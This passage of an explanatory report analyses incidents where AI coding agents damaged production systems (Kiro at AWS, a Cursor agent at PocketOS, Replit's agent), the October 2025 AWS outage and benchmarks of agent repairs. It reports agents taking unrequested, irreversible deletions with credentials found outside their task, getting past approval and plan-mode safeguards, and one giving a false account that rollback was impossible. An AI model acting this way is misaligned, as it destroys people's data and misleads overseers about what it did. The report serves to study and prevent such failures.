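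| Cause | Engineers let Kiro act without intervention | A misconfigured role |
| Second outage | Yes, linked to the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

In both accounts, one cost-reporting service failed in one part of the world while an engineer was using Kiro with more access than intended. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said the employee had "broader permissions than expected" and called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists both versions and gives only an approximate date.

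Neither side has said what issue Kiro was trying to fix, so outsiders cannot judge how unusual its choice was. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal remedy for a test environment defined in Terraform files, but a drastic one for a service that customers are using.

The dispute over a second outage may be a matter of wording. Amazon told the Financial Times that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and then wrote publicly that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". GeekWire notes that, by the newspaper's account, Amazon had acknowledged the incident. Amazon's two statements could both be true if the incident affected only a system outside AWS, but too little is public to settle the question.

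### How a command can miss a two-person rule

Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), but in December it had the permissions of the engineer operating it.

On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. When a command arrives, AWS checks whether the role permits it, but doesn't normally check whether a person or a model wrote it, or whether a colleague has read it. Companies usually enforce a two-person rule in the release process that new code goes through before production, and a command sent straight to AWS under a powerful role bypasses that process.

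Suppose the online shop requires two engineers to approve every change to its data warehouse, and its code-sharing system blocks any pull request with fewer than two approvals. One engineer moved the warehouse to a new region last year, and her role still includes permission to delete it. She asks an agent to clear a stuck setting. The agent runs under her role and deletes the warehouse to rebuild it. AWS accepts the command because her role allows it, and there is no pull request to block. The log attributes the command to her role.

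Amazon has not described exactly how this happened in its own case, so this is only the most likely explanation. Kiro's other safeguard could not have replaced the missing reviewers. Amazon says that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but the engineer who started the task answers the request. That provides one approval instead of two, from someone who already wants the job finished. Judging by Anthropic's figures on permission prompts, that engineer will nearly always say yes.

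Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, so a colleague now has to approve an engineer's access, which also covers any agent acting under that engineer's role. Amazon doesn't say what the colleague reviews. If they approve an hour of access rather than each command, they would not see a deletion coming among the hundreds of commands an agent could run in that hour. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

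### The March 2026 engineering meeting

Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026, leaving customers unable to check out. The retail business discussed its recent outages at a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents containing that reference, which was deleted before the meeting.

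Amazon answered that the discussion was routine, that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". It said its systems had let an engineering team's mistake in that incident spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) also reports a case, possibly the same one, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon could fairly call that a human error because a person made the change, but the engineer got the bad advice from the agent.

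The documents show that somebody at Amazon linked AI-assisted changes to the outages, but not that AI-written code brought down the website. Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon denied this and said that AWS was not involved in these incidents. The peer review introduced after the Kiro outage is therefore a separate measure, and one that Amazon has confirmed.

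### PocketOS: from a test environment to the production database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

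The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key was not the one a service expected. It set out to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a hard disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token to do this, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to the task.

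Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it also authorised every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The agent sent a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation, deleting the volume and its backups in nine seconds.

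A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Railway had never added this delay to the older part of its API that the agent used. People had run automated scripts through that part for years, and immediate deletion worked for them because a well-tested script deletes only what its author chose.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Railway's reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) lists tokens limited to a single workspace, a project or one environment within a project. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make these options obvious.

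A narrower token might not have saved the database, though. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. PocketOS's customers used the production services, so a token for managing those services' web addresses would presumably have had to work in production, where it could probably have deleted the production volume too. Crane needed a token that could change web addresses and nothing else, but Railway offered permissions of that kind only for outside applications that a user logs in to.

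### What came back and what the companies changed

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The missing data came back on Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, as both men confirmed to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Some later coverage, including Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026), still wrongly gives the old backup as the final outcome.

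Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the company restored. Chandler reports that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought someone was already handling the case. Like Grigorev, Crane was relying on a copy he couldn't see. An independent backup would have let him start the recovery himself.

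Railway soon changed its API so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also delayed deleting backups and promised to make the token page clearer. Its documentation now says that one command, which deletes files from a volume, will not run for an AI agent and that a person must run it (Railway). The PocketOS agent had bypassed Railway's command-line program by sending its request directly to the API.

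Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Crane also cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, a setting that is meant to keep an agent from changing anything before a person approves its plan. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, so it is unclear whether either company changed anything in response.

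### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". This reply, which Crane calls "the agent on the record, in writing", made the incident famous.

The agent's answer to Crane is weak evidence about what caused the deletion. A language model answers such a question by generating text that fits the conversation so far. That conversation usually contains the commands the agent has run, so the answer may describe them correctly, but it is written afterward and doesn't record how the model chose the command. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely response to an angry owner, whatever led to the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warns that agents may produce apologetic text to please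 the user. In *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*, a post on Cursor's forum, another user quotes an agent that had wiped a test database as saying "I sincerely apologize! You're absolutely right".

Parts of the PocketOS confession can be checked against other evidence. Railway confirms the deletion, and Abdelwahab reproduces the request Crane published. The agent also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless a user asks for them, which Crane says matches Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own rules. Read literally, that rule didn't cover the deletion, because git is a program that stores versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. If the project's other rules were no broader, PocketOS's instructions had a gap, which is easy to miss because the agent claimed to have broken every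 rule.

The agent's explanation that it had guessed is harder to check. It wrote that it had not looked into whether staging and production shared the volume, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether they did. If they did, PocketOS needed to give each environment its own storage, but that would not have prevented the deletion if the agent had simply picked the wrong volume. An investigator could settle this with Railway's record of which services used the volume and a log of what the agent had read before it sent the request.

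### Replit's agent was wrong about the backup

An agent's false explanation can also hinder recovery. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build applications by describing them in ordinary language. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change production.

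The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. He concluded that the agent had either invented its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Someone who believed the agent might have spent weeks collecting the records again, or overwritten the old data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future. The quickest way to do that is to check the list of backups or ask the company that stores them.

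Asked why it had deleted the data, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A log could show the empty queries and the command that followed, but it couldn't confirm that the agent panicked. An investigator working from the log would ask why an agent doing development work could write to the live database, while one who accepts the agent's explanation may look for ways to prevent it from panicking instead.

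Replit seems to have asked the second question. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. With separate databases, the limit on the agent's access no longer depends on the agent obeying an instruction. The planning mode works only if the code enforcing it does, as the bug in Cursor's Plan Mode illustrates.

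### Credentials made for agents

Giving each agent its own identity would have solved the problem Amazon describes. The shop's repair agent could have an account called `repair-agent`, limited to the access its repairs need. If it tried to delete the warehouse, AWS would block it, however much access the engineer who started it had. The log would also record the agent's commands under its own name. When an agent uses an engineer's identity, someone reading the log later may not be able to tell which of them ran a command.

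Carefully limiting the agent's account would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent used a different key. An agent can use any credential it finds, so the team also has to keep tokens out of project files or run the agent in a container where it can't read the rest of the computer.

A short lifetime makes forgotten tokens much less dangerous. Suppose an engineer creates one token a month, for a job that takes ten minutes. If the tokens never expire, an agent searching the engineer's laptop in December could find twelve that work. If each expires after 15 minutes, an agent could find a working token during only three hours of the whole year.

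Short key lifetimes also help when a person steals the keys. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway and decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Developers commonly keep passwords and keys in such settings, so a customer whose keys had already expired would have had far less to replace.

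A company can also give the agent no deletion rights. The agent would submit a request, and a separate service with its own credential would carry out the deletion after a person confirmed it. Financial regulations often require a similar separation between making a change and approving it. Crane wants confirmation that "cannot be auto-completed by an agent", and suggests typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. Typing the name would fail, since an agent can do that just as it can type "yes" for Terraform. Email would also fail if the agent could read the inbox. A prompt on the engineer's phone would be safer.

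Railway's 48-hour delay needs no approver, but it only helps if someone notices the loss within that time. PocketOS noticed at once because its software stopped working. If an agent deleted the shop's archive of old orders, which the accountant opens once a quarter, the 48 hours would probably pass before anyone looked.

Railway has only partly moved towards separate identities for agents. Its server for agents issues short-lived tokens, and users choose which projects an agent can reach. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's built-in agent replaced a database and deleted the disk with its data. Nobody has confirmed that report. Railway's September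 *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes connecting agents through the user's existing login, and in a sample session on its page for coding agents, the agent's output includes "signed in as you" (Railway). This is convenient to set up, but the agent still acts under a person's name.

### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon argues that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". This is true of the access, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, and anyone holding Crane's token could have deleted the PocketOS volume. The argument also supports narrower roles, a sensible remedy that protects against careless engineers, agents and thieves.

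The agent may still have made a difference. A person fixing a password in a test environment would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and then use it to delete a disk. Crane knew what the token was for, and would have had to forget that to use it this way. The Verge's reporter likewise doubted that an engineer would scrap and rebuild a system to make a change except in dire circumstances. Abdelwahab adds that people usually stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to keep going.

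The companies' explanations also suit their businesses. Amazon sells Kiro and blamed the engineer's access. Railway sells the infrastructure, and Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" for calling the old endpoint, though Railway also admitted flaws in its own design. Crane, who had stored the token in a file, mostly blamed Cursor and Railway. Each identified something that contributed, and the PocketOS incident required the agent's choice, the stored token and an endpoint that deleted data immediately.

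Neither Amazon nor Railway has published figures on how often engineers and agents with the same access destroy production data. The known cases are a poor guide, because an agent's deletion makes the news more easily than an engineer's. But agents could be the greater risk even if they were exactly as careful. As an illustration, assume that one command in 100,000 is a disastrous mistake, whoever issues it. An engineer who runs ten commands a week under a powerful role has about a 0.5% chance of a disaster in a year. An agent that runs 500 a week has a chance of

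1 − 0.99999²⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. A more capable model may lower the error rate, but companies are also likely to give it more work. Crane had used one of Anthropic's best models. Three months later, the Russian security site SecurityLab (2026) reported that a newer one, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production environment for a test environment and destroyed a database, which backups restored only in part.

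## The AWS outage of October 2025: automation that could not repair its own error

In the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, programs that updated a database service's network addresses without a person reviewing each change deleted the addresses by mistake and then could not restore them. The programs followed fixed rules, and nobody has reported that a language model was involved. AWS has given much more detail about this failure than Amazon has given about Kiro, so outsiders can follow how automated maintenance obstructed its own recovery.

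The outage stopped Signal from working and caused problems for Slack and Zoom, according to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* *‘The reality is it's all very concentrated’*, a news report by Riddle and O'Brien (2025), described the affected data centres in Virginia as the world's internet chokepoint in its headline. Three days after the outage, AWS published its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, following its policy in *Post-Event Summaries* of explaining failures that broadly affect customers. Gergely suspected that the summary left out key details, such as why one program had fallen behind. Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, supplied several of them in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

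### How programs find DynamoDB

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS's customers and many of its own services use. A program reaches it through a fixed name. The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, translates that name into the numerical address of a load balancer. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, and their capacity changes all the time, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically.

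A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the Enactor, installs the plan in AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors in separate parts of the region. Each does the same work independently, so updates continue if one breaks.

An Enactor creates a complete new set of records, then switches the public name to point to it. It keeps recent sets so engineers can quickly return to one, and deletes much older ones. Before changing a name, it takes a lock that stops other Enactors from changing that name at the same time. It waits and tries again if another Enactor holds the lock.

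### The deletion of the plan in use

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then started. It failed to get the lock several times in a row and did not repeat the check after this delay. The table shows what followed, using invented plan numbers.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Faster Enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, then waits | Works normally | 109 |
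| 2 | Still waiting | Installs newer plans, ending with 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 4 | Installs plan 110 over plan 145 | Continues the clean-up | 110 |
| 5 | Continues | Deletes plan 110 because of its age | None |

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, every address for DynamoDB's main domain name in the region disappeared from DNS. DNS still answered queries without reporting an error, but the answers contained no addresses, so programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB.

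The delayed Enactor acted on an out-of-date check, a flaw that can also affect a ZeroOps repair waiting for approval. The faster one treated old plans as unused, which had been safe as long as no Enactor fell far behind. The lock could not prevent either mistake because it only kept two Enactors from changing the same name at once, without checking whether a change was still appropriate.

Demirbas reproduced the race in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). TLA+ is a language for describing a system precisely enough that a program can search the possible orders of events for one that breaks a rule. The race could not occur when the model treated receiving a plan, installing it and cleaning up as one uninterrupted step. When Demirbas split them into three steps, the program found a sequence in which an Enactor deleted the plan in use.

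After the outage, AWS's engineers built their own model and found that the original design did not contain the race condition. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that later incremental changes had introduced it. Even a perfect review of the original design would therefore have missed it.

### Why a newer plan could not fix it

The Enactors constantly checked for new plans, and installing any of them should have restored the addresses. Howard said this would have ended the outage very quickly. A feature meant to help engineers recover from bad plans prevented it.

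Whenever an Enactor installed a plan, it also updated a rollback record to point to the previously active plan. Both changes had to succeed, or neither would take effect. After the deletion, there was no active plan for the rollback record to point to. The code could not handle this, so the whole update failed. All three Enactors had the same flaw, so none of them could install a new plan.

Engineers had to repair the records themselves. Hundreds of alarms went off for the responsible team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find it, according to Kazuya's transcript. The plans had long random identifiers that tired people struggled to compare, and many recovery tools needed a working Enactor.

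By 12:38 a.m. the engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records. By 1:15 they had reconnected some internal services and repaired important tools, and by 2:25 they had restored all the records. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as their systems discarded stored DNS replies that contained no address.

### Retries that kept the server manager overloaded

The addresses were missing for 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the wider outage continued for almost 12 more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, failed next.

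A program manages EC2's physical machines by holding a lease on each one, a temporary record that it must renew every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the night. Virtual servers already running stayed up, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the manager tried to re-establish leases across the whole region. It had so many leases to process that attempts timed out before they finished and went back in the queue, so the queue did not clear. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

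Researchers use the term "metastable" for a failure that outlasts its trigger in this way. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a simple case in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*. A server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client that gets no answer within five seconds retries, up to five times. For ten minutes, new requests rise to 15 a second, and the queue fills to its limit of 150.

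A request at the back of that queue waits about 150 ÷ 10 = 15 seconds. By then, the client has given up and sent another. If every attempt times out, 5 new requests a second become 5 × 6 = 30, three times what the server can handle, so the queue stays full after the surge ends. With a limit of 35 requests, the wait is about 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers in time and the simulated server recovers.

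Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) and found that retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers usually had to reduce the load before the system could recover. The sample came largely from public incident reports, which favour severe cases. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

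### Health checks that removed working capacity

EC2 could start servers again by 5:28 a.m., but the program that sends them their network settings had a large backlog. From 6:21 its delays grew, and new servers ran without the network connections they needed.

AWS's load balancers use automatic health checks to find broken equipment and stop sending traffic to it. During the outage, these checks tested new servers before their network settings had fully arrived. Some checks failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy, then passed on the next attempt. Equipment therefore repeatedly left and rejoined service. This extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole zones of capacity out of use. The remaining equipment sometimes could not carry the traffic.

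Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which returned all the healthy equipment to service and stopped the connection errors. They switched the failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, had a similar problem that lasted longer. When credentials on a warehouse's machines expire, Redshift's automation replaces the machines. During the outage it started replacing machines but could not get the new EC2 servers it needed, which left the warehouses unable to answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered. If the online shop had kept `daily_revenue` in one of those warehouses, its manager could have gone without the dashboard for two mornings.

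### Two repair agents on one pipeline

Within days of the outage, Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* connected it to AI agents and raised the question of what happens when such automation amplifies a problem. No published incident shows two repair agents failing in the ways described below, which are inferred from the AWS outage and applied to the shop.

Suppose the shop runs two repair agents so that one can continue if the other hangs. Each repair of `daily_revenue` creates a new version of the table, and a pointer sets which version the dashboard reads. Agent A confirms that no newer version exists, starts building version 10 and gets stuck behind a slow query. Meanwhile, agent B builds version 15, publishes it and starts deleting old versions. Agent A then finishes and moves the pointer to version 10, which agent B deletes as an old version. The dashboard is now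 empty, although both agents followed reasonable instructions.

The shop could prevent this by making the warehouse repeat agent A's check in the same step that moves the pointer, and reject the change if another version has become current. It could also block the warehouse from deleting the version the pointer refers to. Working on branches, as in Bauplan, would keep unfinished versions out of production, but the merge and the clean-up would still need these checks.

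Retries could cause trouble after the warehouse has been down. Suppose 60 delayed jobs start at once when it returns. Each would take one minute alone, but the warehouse divides its capacity equally, so all 60 need an hour. The agents restart any job that has run for 30 minutes, when every job is half finished. If the agents cancel the old copies, half an hour of work is lost and the same thing happens again. If they leave the old copies running, the warehouse has 120 jobs, or 180 if both agents restart each one.

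Running ten jobs at a time would avoid the problem. Each batch would take ten minutes, no job would reach the limit, and all 60 would finish within the hour.

The agents could also trust a monitor that the fault also affects. Suppose the monitor checks each table by querying the warehouse. When the warehouse is slow, the query times out and a healthy table looks broken. Agent B then takes the table offline and rebuilds it, which slows the warehouse further and makes more tables look broken to agent A.

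*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind in conventional software at a large gaming platform. After some servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and failed to send the regular signals that showed they were running. A management program put the silent servers to sleep and woke replacements. Servers went to sleep immediately but took longer to wake, so the load on the remaining servers rose and they failed to send their signals too. The cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

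The proposed remedy is to postpone any action that could destabilise another part of the system until the stabilising actions have worked, and to cancel it if it is no longer needed. The redesigned manager waits for a replacement to start before putting a server to sleep. In the shop, an agent would leave the old table online until the rebuilt one was ready. A monitor that read file times from storage, without using the warehouse, would also give the agents independent evidence.

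These remedies concern the rules around the agents, and engineers can model and test those rules much as AWS did. It is harder to model which repair a language model will choose. An agent might have noticed that the missing plan was blocking the rollback record and worked around it, or it might have improvised a repair that did more damage.

### When to switch automation off

By 5:38 a.m. on 20 October, AWS had disabled the Planner and Enactors in every region. Its engineers did not yet fully understand the race, but they knew it could happen anywhere. In the other regions, existing records stayed in place and customers could still reach DynamoDB. AWS could no longer add capacity automatically, which Howard said was acceptable because the company plans capacity weeks or months ahead.

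Switching off automation makes sense when it is acting on false information or when the same fault could occur elsewhere, provided that the system can safely stay as it is. The health checks were acting on false information, and the Enactors in other regions could have hit the same fault. Switching off the Enactors in Virginia would not have been enough, because freezing the records would have preserved an empty list, so engineers there had to restore a good state first.

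The shop can usually pause its pipeline for a few hours, because the dashboard will still show yesterday's figures. It could pause both agents automatically if they changed the same table twice in an hour. The pause mechanism should not depend on either agent. Revoking their write access in the warehouse would work even if an agent had stopped responding, though someone would still have to check for half-finished repairs and for unnoticed errors from earlier repairs.

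Pausing automation is also risky. During the four and a half hours that AWS's automatic failover was off, engineers would have had to handle any real failure themselves. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) argues that switches for turning off automation are useful only if responders have the expertise to know when to use them. Engineers at a company that lets agents handle every routine failure may get too little practice to develop that expertise.

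### Why AWS switched the automation back on

AWS had a tested fix for the race condition by 22 October and was running the DNS automation again in every region by 28 October, rather than going back to manual updates. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each large region, and people could not update them quickly enough to keep up with traffic shifts and machine failures.

Such automation usually works, so most of what it does goes unnoticed. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, write that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the "vast majority" of failures in the public cloud. This is plausible, although they give no figures and AWS has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The three Enactors had presumably kept DNS updates going through many smaller faults that AWS never had to explain publicly.

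Surfing Complexity says that automation reduces common failures but introduces new ones that are rarer and potentially much worse. Automation could still reduce the total delay, as an invented example shows. Suppose the shop has 300 faults a year, each of which delays one table by four hours if it waits for an engineer. That is 1,200 table-hours of delay a year. Automation repairs all of these faults promptly, but once every two years it goes wrong and delays all 60 tables for 15 hours. That is 900 table-hours every two years, or an average of 450 a year, well under half the delay without automation.

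The total doesn't show whether the tables failed one at a time or all together. When one table is late, staff can use the other 59 and check the repair against them. But the shop has no figures if all 60 fail together, and its engineers face a problem they have never seen before.

AWS responded by adding more automation. A new control limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and EC2 will accept less new work as its queue grows. These changes address what happened in October, but they also add rules that could interact with the rest of the system in ways nobody has foreseen.

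## Experiments: how often agents' repairs are correct

To measure how often automated repairs go wrong, researchers give agents a pipeline to build or a broken system to repair, then compare the result with a known right answer. In the tests published in autumn 2026, the best agents nearly always built a pipeline that worked once, but they found the cause of a data fault, or repaired a live system, only about two-thirds of the time. Scores depend heavily on how strictly the researchers check the work.

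### Building a pipeline

ELT-Bench, released in 2025, has 100 tasks. In each, the agent must load data from several sources into a warehouse and write SQL to turn it into specified tables, of which there are 203 across all tasks. A table counts as correct only if its columns match the reference answer. In the original test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 loaded the data in 37% of the tasks and got 1% of the tables right.

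In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same agent program and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent loaded the data successfully in 96% of the tasks, but only 23% of the tables were right. The researchers examined all 660 mismatched columns and attributed a third of them to faults in the benchmark. In one, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441 and the reference answer gave it as 4.41 per cent. For 30 columns, no reasonable query produced the reference answer. Three data engineers wrote their own queries for those 30, and any two engineers agreed only 58% of the time on average.

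With the grading corrected, the agent got 66 of the 203 tables right, or 33%. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so current agents would probably do better, but no newer run seems to be available. Most of the agent's real mistakes were faulty calculations or joins that lost or multiplied rows. For example, if the online shop joined its orders to its customer list wrongly, every order from an unlisted customer would be dropped and the job would still finish normally.

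*DeepPrep* (Fan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower task, in which an agent turns several messy tables into one clean table that someone has described in words. The system can return to an earlier step when a later result shows that the step was wrong. For example, it may average film ratings by genre before noticing that some films have the genre "Sci-Fi, Action", which it should have split first. The system runs on small open models and was about as accurate as OpenAI's GPT-5, at a fifteenth of the running cost. GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, scored 67% or 72%, depending on the method.

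Snowflake wrote a benchmark of 103 tasks that involve building and fixing pipelines. Snowflake reports that its agent, CoCo, completed more of them than Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, at lower cost. Because Snowflake also sells CoCo, the result needs to be replicated independently.

### Rules that catch some silent errors

In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Khurana (2026) tested a system called ADP-MA on 556 tasks from four existing benchmarks. Three permanent agents plan, assign and monitor the work, and temporary agents write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 91% of 299 data-science exercises but only 45% of 105 multi-step scientific pipelines. About 8% of those pipelines crashed, so nearly half finished but gave a wrong answer.

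ADP-MA's monitor looks for such errors with fixed rules and no language model. It compares the rows going into each step with the rows coming out, and warns if a step loses at least 30% of them, multiplies them several times, or raises the share of missing values by 20 percentage points. It rates a loss of 90% or more as critical. In one astronomy task, the agent's code wrongly treated the first row of each file as column names. Joining the files then produced 260 times as many rows as it should have, without any error message. The monitor caught the error on a sample of 100 rows.

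A filter that dropped 95% of the shop's orders would set off the critical alarm, but one that dropped 100 of 400 orders would set off nothing, because 25% is below the threshold. The shop's revenue job correctly turns 400 orders into one daily total, which reduces the number of rows by 99.75%, so the team would have to exempt the job or ignore an alarm every night. Khurana chose the thresholds by trying them on 30 tasks and acknowledges this trade-off.

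*Fail Loudly* (2026) compares two data-analysis systems on 1,054 tasks. One of them, RADAR, checks while it works how the input tables relate to each other and whether each result has the required form. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model, 28.1% of the answers RADAR delivered contained a silent error, meaning they were wrong without any warning, compared with 41.8% for the other system. The checks helped most with faulty transformations, which affected 3.7% of RADAR's answers and 12.4% of the other system's.

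### Pipelines that work only once

Most benchmarks run the finished pipeline once on fixed data, but in production, records arrive late, out of order, or twice because a job crashed and restarted. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) had eleven models write pipelines for 40 tasks, five times each. The models could test their work on one clean batch and correct it twice. Kothari then reran the finished pipelines with the same records arriving in these ways. A pipeline passed if its final table matched one recalculated from the complete data.

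Most of the failures were double counting. One pipeline added a sale only if its number was not already in the history table. This check catches a duplicate that arrives the next day, but when both copies arrive in the same batch, neither is in the table yet, so the pipeline adds both. Revenue came out at 675 instead of 425, 59% too high, and no error appeared.

The table shows how often pipelines that passed the single run were silently wrong afterwards. The last column shows the results when the agent's instructions included a paragraph warning that data might arrive late, twice or out of order.

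| Model | Passed the single run | Silently wrong later | Silently wrong later, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 48.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 52.2% | 35.1% |

The weakest of the eleven, Mistral's Codestral, reached 79.2% without the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models stronger than the top two in the table, and those may not need the warning.

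Sonnet 5's improvement is smaller when crashes are counted as failures, with its failure rate falling only from 51% to 44%. After the warning, its pipelines crashed in 37% of cases instead of 9%, largely because the model had added rules that reject duplicate records and stop the job. A crash at least raises an alarm, though a repair agent may respond by removing the new rule.

Four working data engineers wrote pipelines for five of the tasks. About two thirds of their pipelines passed the single run, and more than half of those were silently wrong later. The engineers were unpaid and had no chance to correct their work after a test, so this is weak evidence about engineers in general, but it suggests that a person's pipeline needs the same test. Kothari wrote all the tasks and reference answers alone and ran them on one database program, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other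 systems.

### Finding the cause of a fault

A repair agent has to find a fault before it can fix it. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, planted single faults in working data systems and asked agents to name the table or other object responsible. In one case, daily revenue is reported as $124 million instead of $127 million because a table three steps upstream supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Seven commercial models, all available by early July 2026, each attempted 64 such tasks twice. They were right 48% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 69%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst, with 20%.

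Kwok and colleagues also recorded what each agent inspected. They called a correct answer unsupported if the agent had inspected less than half of the objects that link the fault to its symptom. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported. All of these involved faults that raised an error, where the message often reveals the cause. When the data were wrong but no error was raised, agents that found the cause had always inspected at least half of the linking objects. The measure would undercount the relevant evidence an agent inspected if the agent reached the right answer by a valid route that the researchers did not expect.

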